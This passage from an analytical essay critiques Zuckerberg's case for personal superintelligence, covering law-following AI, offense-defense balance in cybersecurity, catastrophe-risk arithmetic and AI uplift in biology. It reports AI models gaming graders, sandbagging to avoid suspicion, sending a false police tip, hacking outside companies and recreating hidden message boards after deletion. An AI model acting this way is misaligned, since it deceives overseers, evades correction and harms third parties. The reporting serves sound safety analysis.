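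The tendency also appeared in 14 coding tests, where the models increasingly adopted the programming style they believed the grader liked, even when they believed users or developers wanted another. In a separate experiment, the researchers tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. The average shift toward the grader's preference was 33 points in the ordinary model and 86 in a version that others had trained to cheat on tests.

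None of these o3 versions had received safety training, so the percentages don't describe a product that people use. They still undermine Zuckerberg's step 4, because a billion users could be satisfied with a loyal agent or with one that had learned to produce whatever gets approval. The second kind might behave quite differently on a task it expected nobody to check.

Better tests may not show whose goals an agent follows, because models can recognize when they are being tested. Højmark and colleagues describe GPT-5.5 treating a conflict between grader and user as a test and siding with the user. They also cite Anthropic's documentation of its Claude Mythos model, which describes a model that obtained a test's answers without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

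### Going around the rules to finish a job

In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their models had done unwanted things to real organizations. Anthropic published one such account in October. The company had told Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms in general. On July 18 the model came to a page about an unsolved murder and sent the Philadelphia police a tip. It claimed to have seen someone matching the description near the scene, though the site gave no description of the killer.

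The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The police learned of it only on October 7, when Anthropic told them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic's report also described Claude models exploiting software flaws on outside servers and bypassing restrictions to reach paid data. Anthropic calls most of these cases "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around the obstacle instead of stopping. Anthropic is changing its training and has cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behavior.

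Meta had its own incident, which became public in August, days before Zuckerberg's essay. According to Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Muse Spark 1.1 broke into another company during a cybersecurity test and changed its internal systems. Fortune (2026) reported that an outside testing company had given the model internet access by mistake. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) also attributes similar incidents at Anthropic to configuration errors, but says that an OpenAI agent got onto the internet through its own efforts. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a test. They had been helping one another through message boards that OpenAI didn't know about. Platformer reports that when OpenAI found and deleted the boards, the agents made new ones.

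The Meta incident is weak evidence of disloyalty, because its testers were measuring hacking ability and a human mistake let the model reach a real company. Anthropic defends Claude similarly, saying that in its hacking incidents the models stuck to their exercises, sometimes tried to stop, and never hid evidence. It considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use. But when researchers edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions. The false murder tip came from a task unrelated to hacking.

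OpenAI's case is more troubling because the agents undid a correction. Anthropic has also published case studies in which models pursued their own aims against a user's instructions, for example by protecting another model or steering a human coworker. It reports substantial progress against the blackmail it had found in earlier tests, so training can reduce at least some of this behavior. Aguirre cited the hacking incidents when he asked why Meta thinks that it, or anyone, could control something far more capable.

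In the cases of persistence, the owner might not mind. If her agent obtains paid data without paying, she has what she asked for, and the publisher bears the loss. Billions of owners could each check that their agent had served them well and see no reason to report how it did so.

### Agents that refuse illegal orders

O'Keefe and colleagues propose a limit on loyalty that would protect both the publisher and the tenant. A law-following AI serves its owner but refuses illegal orders and won't use illegal means for a lawful purpose. They contrast it with an "AI henchman", which is loyal and treats the law only as a source of risk. An effective henchman would break the law selectively, so it would forge the landlord's notice only if the tenant seemed unlikely to check. O'Keefe and colleagues think there may be a market for henchmen unless the law discourages them.

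A human assistant who receives an illegal order may refuse out of conscience or fear of prison. An agent whose only aim is to please its owner has neither reason to refuse. Suing the owner afterward may not be enough, and it can seem unfair if the owner's instruction was innocent and the agent chose a criminal way to carry it out.

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that agents should follow the law rather than a company's idea of ethics because, in a democracy, the law has more legitimacy than any other source of values. It is also usually more precise than moral principles, and courts can settle disputes about what it means. The proposal could serve Zuckerberg's aim of respecting different values. O'Keefe and colleagues note that if agents reliably obeyed the law, developers and users could give them a wider variety of values, because legal limits would already prevent most of the harm that value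 alignment is meant to prevent.

Their case is strongest for agents that work for governments, where immunity rules often protect officials from lawsuits. They are unsure what the law should require of private people's agents before release.

One objection to law-following agents is that some laws are unjust. The argument from legitimacy depends on democracy. In a country where insulting the ruler is a crime, a law-following agent would refuse to help write a poem satirizing the ruler. If the agent ran on a computer in Virginia, someone would also have to decide which country's law it should follow. Even good laws can become oppressive if nobody can ever break them. The workshop participants noted that people resent perfect enforcement of traffic rules they support, and that legislators never expected some rarely enforced rules to apply so strictly.

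O'Keefe and colleagues concede much of this. They don't want agents to obey every law perfectly, and they accept that legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop. They would give priority to basic criminal law, constitutional law and the core of tort law, which covers injuries to other people. This priority resolves the jaywalking case but not the satirical poem, because the criminal law may be the worst part of a dictatorship's legal system.

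Interpreting the law is another difficulty. An agent that followed its own reading might reach eccentric conclusions and act on them. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would decide. The agent would have to exclude some factors from that prediction, such as its chances of bribing the judge or hiding the evidence. Also, many rules that bind governments never reach a court.

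Relying on courts would also give judges unusual power, because one judge's ruling could change the behavior of every law-following agent at once. To reduce that danger, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that panels of judges chosen at random from around the country should hear such disputes first.

The law also has gaps, because legislators wrote it for people. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that some actions are harmless when humans take them but damaging when AI systems take them at superhuman speed or on a huge scale. For example, many agents together might learn to get around the rules against manipulating financial markets. Many crimes also depend on what the offender intended, and it is hard to say what an AI system intends.

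The technical objection may be the hardest to answer. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, argues that alignment research undermines the assumption that developers can durably build legal compliance into an agent. Højmark and colleagues' results lend this objection some support. A model that breaks its promises when it thinks the grader wants it to might obey the law for equally shallow reasons. Developers would have trouble telling a law-following agent from a henchman in testing, because a capable henchman would also obey the law whenever it expected to be caught breaking it.

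## Would many superintelligences keep one another in check?

Zuckerberg's plan does not need every agent to be law-abiding. If one person's agent turns to crime, he expects other people's agents, along with the police and the military, to stop it. In Meta's August essay, the balance-of-power argument runs roughly like this:

1. People hold different values, and some of those values conflict.
2. A single superintelligence would have to put some people's values above others', so it couldn't be benevolent to everyone.
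3. People and institutions with competing interests restrain one another.
4. Superintelligent systems with different owners would do the same.
5. So the safest course is to give everyone a superintelligence.

Steps 1 and 2 are plausible, but they show only that a single system would disappoint some people. Citizens of a democracy disagree about many things but still share one army and one supreme court, and few would prefer private armies. The argument therefore depends on steps 3 and 4.

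Zuckerberg also uses "balance" in two senses. Among rival agents, he means that nobody is strong enough to dominate, but when he writes about crime he means superiority, because the people who contain bad actors "must always have a greater balance of power and resources". He wants individuals to be strong enough to resist a tyrannical government, and the government to be strong enough to contain criminals, who are also individuals. But if a government has enough compute to contain every criminal, it can probably contain every dissident too.

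### Three thought experiments

In Zuckerberg's thought experiments about a lawyer, a security expert and a business, the outcome is bad when only one person or firm has a superintelligence and good when everybody does.

A person with the only superintelligent lawyer could win cases they deserved to lose. If everyone had one, two equally good lawyers might cancel each other out and leave the case to be decided on its merits, as Zuckerberg hopes. But that would depend on a judge, rules that give each side time to answer, and officials who enforce the result. The example doesn't show what two equally capable opponents would do without a judge. It also would work only if answering a claim is about as easy as making one.

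Zuckerberg argues that a business with the only superintelligence would outcompete all the others, while universal access would make the economy more dynamic. Rivals don't have to be equal for this to work. When a bakery loses its customers to a better one, the town gets better bread and the losing baker can try something else. Competition has this effect because the law forbids the most direct ways of beating a rival, such as burning down the shop, and because the losing baker loses only money. Zuckerberg also assumes that superintelligence would be the main difference between firms. If every firm had it, the advantage would go to those with the most of whatever was still scarce, such as compute, capital and customer data.

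Only the cybersecurity example involves an attack. Zuckerberg writes that one person with a cybersecurity superintelligence could break into almost any system, but that if everyone had one, it would help "harden and update every system". For that, defenders must get the capability no later than attackers do, use it on every system that matters, and install the fixes before anyone exploits the flaws. If a hospital and a criminal gang got the same model one morning, the gang could attack with it that afternoon, while the hospital might wait months for its scanner manufacturer to approve an update.

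### Offense, defense and what happens when both sides invest more

A technology is offense-dominant if attacking with it is cheaper or easier than defending against it, and defense-dominant if the reverse is true. Machine guns and barbed wire favored defense in the First World War. In computing, the usual example of a defense-dominant technology is encryption, because a phone can scramble a message in a fraction of a second, but unscrambling it without the key should take longer than any attacker can wait.

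Equal strength can keep two rivals safe if defense is easier than attack. If attack is easier, each has more to fear and more reason to strike first. The political scientist Robert Jervis made this argument about states in 1978, though some later scholars think easy attack can sometimes discourage war. So step 3 of Zuckerberg's argument depends on whether the technology favors attack or defense, as well as on the number of rivals.

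*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines how the balance between attack and defense changes when both sides invest more. Earlier scholars had often expressed this balance as a fixed ratio, so that an attacker who needs $3 million to overcome $1 million of defense would need $6 million to overcome $2 million. The paper shows that the ratio can change as investment grows. For example, a wall along half a border gives little protection because attackers can go around it, so extending it along the whole border far more than doubles the protection.

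Their model of hacking concerns zero-days, which are software flaws that an attacker has found and the defender hasn't. Suppose a program has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them at random and the defender finds *D*. The defender has missed a fraction (*N* − *D*)/*N* of all the flaws, so the attacker can expect to have

*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

zero-days, as long as neither side's effort is more than enough to find all *N*. With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are:

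| Flaws each side finds | Share the defender has missed | Expected zero-days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 |

Better tools help attackers at first, because the two sides find different flaws and attackers can exploit the ones defenders miss. Later they help defenders, who miss fewer and fewer flaws as the tools improve. Zuckerberg's claim about cybersecurity therefore has a reasonable theoretical basis, at least for tools that can find nearly every flaw. But the model also predicts that security will get worse before it improves, and that it will be worst when each side finds half the flaws.

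The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws, although companies release new code every day. It also assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If both use similar AI tools, they may find many of the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe calculate that this overlap would favor the defender.

The model also has only one attacker, while Zuckerberg's plan would create many. Suppose defenders have together found nine of the ten flaws, and twenty criminals working separately each find one at random. Each criminal has a 10% chance of finding the flaw that the defenders missed, so the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Spreading the tools also adds defenders, who can share what they find, but with so many attackers, finding most of the flaws isn't enough.

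Defense doesn't always win in the end. For the balance to shift in its favor, defenders must eventually be able to cover every point where an attack could succeed. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is possible against missiles. In the model they use, if the attacker fires *A* missiles, the defender fires *D* interceptors, each interceptor has a probability *P* of stopping its target, and a missile that gets through hits with probability *Q*, the expected number of hits is

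*Q* × *A* × (1 − *P*)^(*D*/*A*).

Suppose *P*, the chance that an interceptor stops its missile, is 80%, and every missile that gets through hits. If an attacker fires ten missiles at ten interceptors, two will hit on average, and with a hundred of each, twenty will. A screen of interceptors with no gaps would change this, but interceptors packed that closely would get in one another's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defense might eventually win against swarms of drones, since defending drones can hover and coordinate, but they aren't sure.

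### Buterin's program

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, distrusts centralized power as much as Zuckerberg does, but he doesn't think spreading technology widely is enough. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) proposes speeding up technologies that protect people more than they help attackers, and choosing ones that work without a central authority. The name stands for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. His program covers physical security, biology, computing and information.

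Buterin warns that if people pursue decentralization but neglect defense, and attack stays easy, they face a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone who offers to protect everyone and then rules permanently. This is a serious problem for Zuckerberg's argument, because spreading power widely could then lead to the concentration he wants to avoid.

*My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025) replies to a scenario in which one dominant AI kills almost everyone. Buterin thinks the scenario gives the leading AI enormous new powers but leaves everyone else's defenses roughly where they are today. He would rather strengthen those defenses ("armor the sheep") than try to stop every dangerous actor ("hunt down all the wolves"), because the second approach requires surveillance of everybody, and a powerful AI could take over the surveillance system.

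He sees a role for personal agents in this. A person facing a superhumanly persuasive AI would have a much better chance with a slightly weaker AI of their own that ran locally and pointed out attempts at manipulation. This seems to be one of the best arguments for personal superintelligence, though it depends on manipulation being easier to spot than to produce. His examples are small, such as a Taiwanese app that checks messages on a person's phone.

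Buterin also sees a reason to spread AI capability itself, since he thinks defense becomes hopeless mainly when one actor gets far ahead of everyone else. But he does not think publishing a model justifies speeding up AI research, and he would still prefer superintelligence to arrive later.

Defense has to work in every domain, while an attacker can choose the weakest one. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, a post on an online forum, raises this objection to the program. It grants that some defenses, such as cryptography, work well and can be spread widely, but argues that a single cheap weapon with no good defense could still destroy everything the other defenses protect. A country could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on missile interceptors, and an enemy could still bring a bomb into a port near the capital in a shipping container. The post concludes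 that a central authority must get the most dangerous capabilities first and keep them from everyone else.

The post also claims that spending on defense must grow exponentially while spending on offense grows only linearly. It doesn't derive this, and in Garfinkel and Dafoe's hacking model the opposite happens once defenders have found most of the flaws. But the objection doesn't depend on the claim about spending, because one gap in a defense can be enough for an attack to succeed.

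In an interview with the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, Buterin argued that strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. Cannons made castles useless, yet it isn't clear that war as a whole favors attackers more than it did a thousand years ago. The argument is persuasive about conquest, since an army that breaks through a wall still has to hold the land behind it. It is much less persuasive about harms that do their damage at once, such as an engineered pandemic, because secure computers don't help people who are dying of the disease.

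A commenter on the forum post accepts that many people may get cheap weapons and welcomes this. The commenter argues that ordinary people gained political rights because a peasant with a gun could kill a knight, and that they will lose those rights if only governments can make credible threats. The history is debatable, and many dictators have ruled populations that owned guns. The comment also changes what "balance" means. People would be safe because attackers fear retaliation, rather than because attacks fail. This works only if attackers want to survive and their victims can identify them.

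### Cybersecurity as the test case

Zuckerberg's argument that spreading powerful tools makes people safer should hold more easily in computer security than in most other domains, because a program has a finite number of flaws and a fix costs almost nothing to copy. If the argument fails there, it is unlikely to hold where defenses are physical and expensive.

Zuckerberg argues that widely used open-source software has proven more secure because more people can find and repair its flaws. But in 2019 Garfinkel and Dafoe called the research inconclusive on whether publishing source code helps attackers or defenders more. Zuckerberg also mentions that Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's models broke into, used widely available open models to patch its systems, so in that case defenders benefited from models that nobody could withhold from them.

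AI also helped defenders find important flaws in the autumn of 2026. In the Associated Press report *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) describe flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs websites around the world. They report that Calif, a security startup, used AI to help uncover a bug in Java, another widely used language. Oracle, which owns Java, released an update, and US authorities urged organizations to install it. Zuckerberg expects things to go this way. But such cases make defenders look more successful than they are, because criminals who find a flaw don't announce it.

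*Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues that AI can give average criminals hacking expertise that is now rare. It expects defenders to benefit too, but leaves open which side will gain more. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) doubts that it is useful to predict which side will benefit more overall, since the goal is to help defenders either way.

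Buterin is more confident about the long run. He expects developers to run superhuman bug finders on their code before releasing it, which would leave attackers little to find. He bases this partly on a falling trend in bugs per thousand lines of code. But the trend comes from a survey he had an AI research tool compile, and it depends on developers using the best security techniques, so it isn't strong evidence about ordinary software. He acknowledges he is more optimistic than most experts, and that a bug finder available only to attackers would be dangerous in the short term.

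According to news published by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, Buterin has since cited Firefox maker Mozilla's view that defenders now have a realistic path to finding all security defects. He would keep the most trusted part of a system small and formally verify it, which means proving mathematically that the code meets its specification. The rest would run in sandboxes, isolated environments that limit the damage a program can do.

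Zuckerberg makes a similar prediction for when most of the world's code is "verifiably secure". *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* shows a limit of verification. The blogger fed many unusual inputs to a verified data-compression program and found a memory error in the runtime of Lean, the system that had checked the proof. The proof didn't cover the runtime, even though the program depends on it. Verification can greatly reduce the amount of code that attackers can exploit, but someone also has to secure whatever the verified code runs on.

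### The delay between finding and fixing

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a flaw is harmless once the defender finds it. In practice, it stays dangerous until people install the fix. Suppose defenders find all ten flaws in a program and publish fixes, and people install them on 70% of machines within a month. In the model, the attacker has no flaws left to exploit. But the other 30% of machines still have all ten, and the published fixes may help attackers locate them in the program.

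*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) reports that critical infrastructure can go without security fixes for years or decades. Some systems can't stop running long enough for an update. Others depend on old software whose developer has gone out of business, or have to stay compatible with old equipment. Frequently updated programs such as the Chrome browser are much safer.

Large companies' security spending automatically helps some of their customers, for instance when Apple updates its phones. But many organizations also run software they wrote themselves, and *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that this software needs separate investment. Zuckerberg thinks that giving everyone security tools would protect this "long tail of systems". He may be partly right, since a small town that can't afford a security team might be able to afford an agent that looks after its servers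 day and night. But an agent can't update a water pump controller if the manufacturer no longer exists.

Speed matters even if attackers and defenders have the same AI. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models attackers who must get through several layers of defense before anyone detects them. In the model, a small change in defenders' speed relative to attackers' affects the chance of a breach as much as an exponential change in the number of attacks. But defenders control the system, so they can slow down transfers, lock accounts or require a person to approve risky actions. Attackers also often move slowly to avoid setting off alarms.

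Patching software faster has its own risks. In November 2026 the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications and protects US government secrets, lost its internal network for classified messages. Matishak (2026), in *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*, reports three days of trouble after the agency patched PHP. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems had failed to come back up after patching. If patching can disrupt even the NSA's systems, a county hospital has good reason to delay its own updates.

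This is only one case. Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the Federal Aviation Administration had outages in the same week. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report no evidence that these were connected or that hackers caused them, but they say the work on PHP led to some limited outages and service delays. Matishak (2026) reports in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* that it isn't known whether AI or a person found the flaw behind the NSA's patches.

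### Would a head start for defenders be enough?

If defenders need more time, AI companies can let them use a model that is good at finding vulnerabilities before releasing it to everyone else. Companies did some of this in 2026. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* says that Anthropic kept Claude Mythos from general release because it was so good at finding vulnerabilities, though the blogger mocks the idea that the model was too dangerous to release.

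Zuckerberg also proposes a head start, in which labs would give the government intermediate versions of new models during training so that engineers can repair critical systems before the public gets the finished model. He allows for "potentially some period of advantage" for the government. But he doesn't want to delay releases much, so the head start would last about as long as the rest of the training.

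In the largest known example, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on December 5, 2026 that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses had always existed in the underlying mathematics. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods. They say that the public faces no immediate threat and that the newer post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics, are unaffected. Both plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027 instead of several years from now.

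The two companies are giving themselves up to seven months, with critical systems finishing sooner. Open-weight models trail the best released models in hacking by about the same amount of time, though they may be further behind unreleased models. But most banks, hospitals and governments will be slower than these two AI companies, which knew about the problem before anyone else. If the weaknesses affect encryption as well as digital signatures, the new standards also can't protect old messages that somebody has already copied.

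The two labs made their discoveries separately, which suggests that others could make them too. Anthropic and OpenAI note that American labs are not the only ones doing this research. Still, the early warning was valuable, because people might otherwise have learned about the weaknesses from an attack. Organizations can now begin moving to standards that already exist. Once they have moved, encryption may well be as strongly defense-dominant as people had thought.

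The announcement complicates Zuckerberg's claim that the most dangerous scenario is one in which leading labs train powerful models and keep them for themselves. Defenders can get a head start only if a lab does that for a while. If both labs had released these models immediately, everyone would have had the same capability, and attackers could have used it long before most defenders finished migrating.

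Giving a few large defenders a head start also leaves out the many systems run by smaller organizations. But giving every small organization the tool would also give it to criminals, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that tools for finding vulnerabilities can help attackers too. One option is to distribute fixes widely but release the ability to find new flaws more slowly. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends a similar approach to technology in general, widely distributing technologies that favor defense and tightly controlling those that favor offense and could be catastrophic.

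More time helps defenders only if they can do something useful with it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) argues that some capabilities may favor attackers even when defenders have better models and more compute. It also points out that a leader's advantage shrinks as a field approaches the best possible performance. In software, defenders at that point might have found all the flaws and would no longer need a lead. With missiles, the attacker's could still get through even if both sides had perfect tools.

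The balance-of-power argument is strongest where defenders can find and close nearly every gap before attackers use it, and where people can recover from the attacks that succeed. Much ordinary software could meet these conditions within some years, and giving defenders a head start of several months could prevent a lot of damage in the meantime. For old infrastructure that nobody can update, the head start would have to last until someone replaced the equipment. The argument also requires rival systems to be separate, because copies of one model may share the same flaw, and it fails if one system improves itself far beyond the rest.

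## What if one owner among millions wants a catastrophe?

Altman's 2015 answer to the Dr. Evil question was that the good majority will contain the bad few. This works for burglary, because a town survives a burglary and the police can look for the burglar afterward. But an attack that killed a large part of humanity would be over before anyone could contain it. Safety from such attacks depends on the most dangerous owner, so the good intentions of the average owner help very little.

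Suppose *N* people each own a superintelligence. In a given year, each owner has a probability *p* of trying to cause a catastrophe, and each attempt has a probability *s* of working. Any one owner then causes a catastrophe with probability *ps*. If the owners act independently, the chance that at least one of them succeeds that year is

1 − (1 − *ps*)ᴺ.

Suppose there are a billion owners, one in a million makes an attempt each year, and one attempt in a thousand works. Then *ps* is one in a billion, and the chance of a catastrophe is about 63% a year. To keep that chance below 1%, *ps* must be below about one in 100 billion. Even 1% a year adds up to 39% over fifty years.

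| Owners | Yearly risk if *ps* is one in a billion | Highest *ps* that keeps the risk near 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 million | 0.1% | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 billion | 63% | 1 in 100 billion |

Ten owners would together pose no more risk than a billion, even if each were 100 million times as dangerous as a member of the billion. But they might well be much more dangerous, because a government with its own laboratories has a far higher *s* than a person in a flat, and a small group of owners could include a tyrant.

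Better defense lowers *s*. If defenders stopped 90% of the attempts that would otherwise work, the yearly risk in the billion-owner example would fall from 63% to about 10%. Stopping 99% would cut it to 1%.

### How far to trust the formula

In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), the physician John Sotos used the same mathematics to estimate how long technological civilizations last. *E* is the number of people or groups able to end civilization, and *P* is the chance that each one does so in a given year. The chance of surviving *y* years is (1 − *P*)^(*Ey*), and half of all such civilizations are gone after about 0.7/(*E* × *P*) years. With a billion owners and a *P* of one in a billion, half are gone in about eight months.

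Sotos put the current *E* at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia. He thought biotechnology could raise it quickly, because nearly 180,000 people had written five or more scientific articles on genetic techniques in eight years. If 10,000 people gained the ability and each had a one in ten million chance of using it in a given year, the risk would reach 1% in about a decade. He acknowledged that far fewer people engineer organisms. Nobody has measured *P* either, so the model shows how the risk grows with the number of capable people but not how large it is.

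The formula treats owners as alike and independent. They aren't alike, and Sotos points out that one capable person determined to end civilization is enough. They also aren't fully independent, because whether an attack can work depends on laws of nature that apply to all of them. Suppose there is a 50% chance that no such attack can ever work and a 50% chance that *ps* is two in a billion. The average *ps* is still one in a billion, but the risk in the first year falls from 63% to 43%, because there is no danger in the first case and the risk is 86% a year in the second.

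The value of *s* won't stay fixed either, since each new model may raise it and each new defense may lower it. The formula also ignores what defenders learn from failed attempts. In the billion-owner example, a thousand people make an attempt each year and almost all of them fail. The police would surely notice some of those failures, and governments would probably respond long before an attempt succeeded. But the formula gives the same 63% if only one owner in a billion makes an attempt and every attempt works. In that case the first attack comes without warning, so the separate values of *p* and *s* matter as well as their product.

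### Black balls and recipes for ruin

Nick Bostrom made the best-known version of this argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. As an example, Bostrom imagines that physics had allowed people to make atomic bombs from household materials. No city would have been safe, even if most of its residents were peaceful.

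He hypothesizes that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably prevent crimes, no authority can solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that some would use a black ball. Zuckerberg's plan would let many more people draw and use one, and its private mode would make it harder for anyone to see what they were doing. But the hypothesis is conditional, and nobody knows whether the urn contains a black ball that a lone person could use.

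In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), the physicist Michael Nielsen describes a "recipe for ruin", a simple, inexpensive recipe that a small group with typical education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage. Nobody knows of one today. He thinks people will probably discover one eventually if science continues under present institutions, and that superintelligence would make this happen much sooner. He admits that this view rests largely on intuition, and that people with different training have different intuitions. A detailed argument is hard to make, partly because finding a recipe that humans can already describe doesn't require a superintelligence, and partly because publishing one would be reckless.

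Nielsen argues that an entirely obedient system could do enormous harm if it obeyed someone like the leaders of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult that sought weapons to kill nearly everyone. He thinks the basic issue is how much power a system confers, regardless of whether a person or the system directs that power. Solving alignment in Zuckerberg's sense would therefore raise *s* for an owner who wanted a catastrophe, since a disloyal agent might fail to carry out the plan. Agents that refused illegal orders would answer much of this objection, but owners of open-weight models could train the refusals away.

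Nielsen thinks the danger of a technology depends on the circumstances in which it appears. A pathogen that would devastate one population may do nothing to another that is immune, and missiles are less dangerous if a working shield already exists. This supports Buterin's program of building defenses early. But Nielsen also thinks there may be "dominant" recipes that no defense can stop, and the only protection against those would be not to develop the science that leads to them.

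### Owners who mean well

An owner who means well could also cause a catastrophe. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). If many people can each take an action alone, and each does so whenever they think it would do more good than harm, the most optimistic person decides for everyone.

A gene drive is a genetic change that spreads itself through a wild population, and someone could use one to wipe out a species of mosquito. Suppose that releasing it would be a terrible mistake, and that everyone able to release it is well informed and wants to save lives, but each has a 1% chance of wrongly concluding otherwise. If ten people can release it, the chance that at least one does is about 10%. With a hundred people it is 63%, and with a thousand it is nearly certain.

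The three philosophers recommend that people in this position give weight to what the others think, for instance by following a majority, instead of acting on their own estimate. Personal agents could make this easier by asking other owners' agents before doing anything irreversible, but an agent aligned only with its owner's goals has no particular reason to ask. If most people used the same model, their mistakes would be less independent than the calculation assumes, so fewer people would err alone, but the errors they shared would be larger.

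### Can AI turn a novice into a biologist?

Biology is the usual test case because pathogens copy themselves, so a small release can become a pandemic. For most owners, *s* depends partly on whether AI can make up for their lack of training.

AI can clearly help novices with biology tasks done on a computer. METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models, notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet on eight sets of computer-based tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. The novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than when novices used them.

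The evidence from physical laboratories is much weaker. Two earlier trials had only eight and ten participants, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). One found no benefit from AI, and the other found a trend in its favor but was too small to be conclusive.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either leading AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on tasks modeling the stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who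 judged the results didn't know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). But AI seemed to help with parts of the work, and its users were ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% range is 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have made no difference or more than doubled success. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

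So few people finished that, if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. The conditions were also easier than real life in some ways, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and never asked anyone to combine the stages into one project.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reread the trial participants' conversations and notebooks and found that the models had often given bad advice. This weakens the trial as evidence that the need for hands-on skill protects the world from amateurs, which is how many people took it. In one task, the original analysis counted 56 AI users as having made the right choices before the hands-on work began. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used an approach that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded.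 Counting only those 29, the success rate at the hands-on stage was 41%, not 21%. Some of the people the models misled might have failed anyway. But Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a repeat of the trial might well find a larger benefit from AI.

*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak safeguard. Machines may also do some of the manual work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a scholarly review, calls the laboratory evidence mixed but notes that AI-driven systems have already planned and carried out physical experiments themselves.

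Trials have trouble keeping up with the models. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends running them every six months, and says nobody yet knows whether they overstate or understate real effects. Companies therefore rely on quicker tests. The AI company Reflection had novices write plans with either its new model or Kimi K3, to see whether releasing its own would add to the danger. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says the study was too small for statistical significance and involved no laboratory work. Comparing each new model with one already available could also let through a long series of small increases in danger that add up to a large one.

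Laboratory skill is only part of *s*. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold benefit from AI. The estimated increase in risk is much smaller than the increase in skill, but a doubled chance of a pandemic would still be very serious.

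### Zuckerberg's reply

Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, writes in the August essay that he approaches biological risk with "additional humility" because there are few precedents. He argues that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely caused significant trouble, perhaps because, unlike cybercrime, it isn't profitable. He wants labs to keep reducing the risk in their models, and governments to control the production and distribution of dangerous materials, which he expects to be easier than controlling knowledge. He also wants treatments to be developed and approved faster. If harmful examples begin to appear, he says, "we should adjust our strategy".

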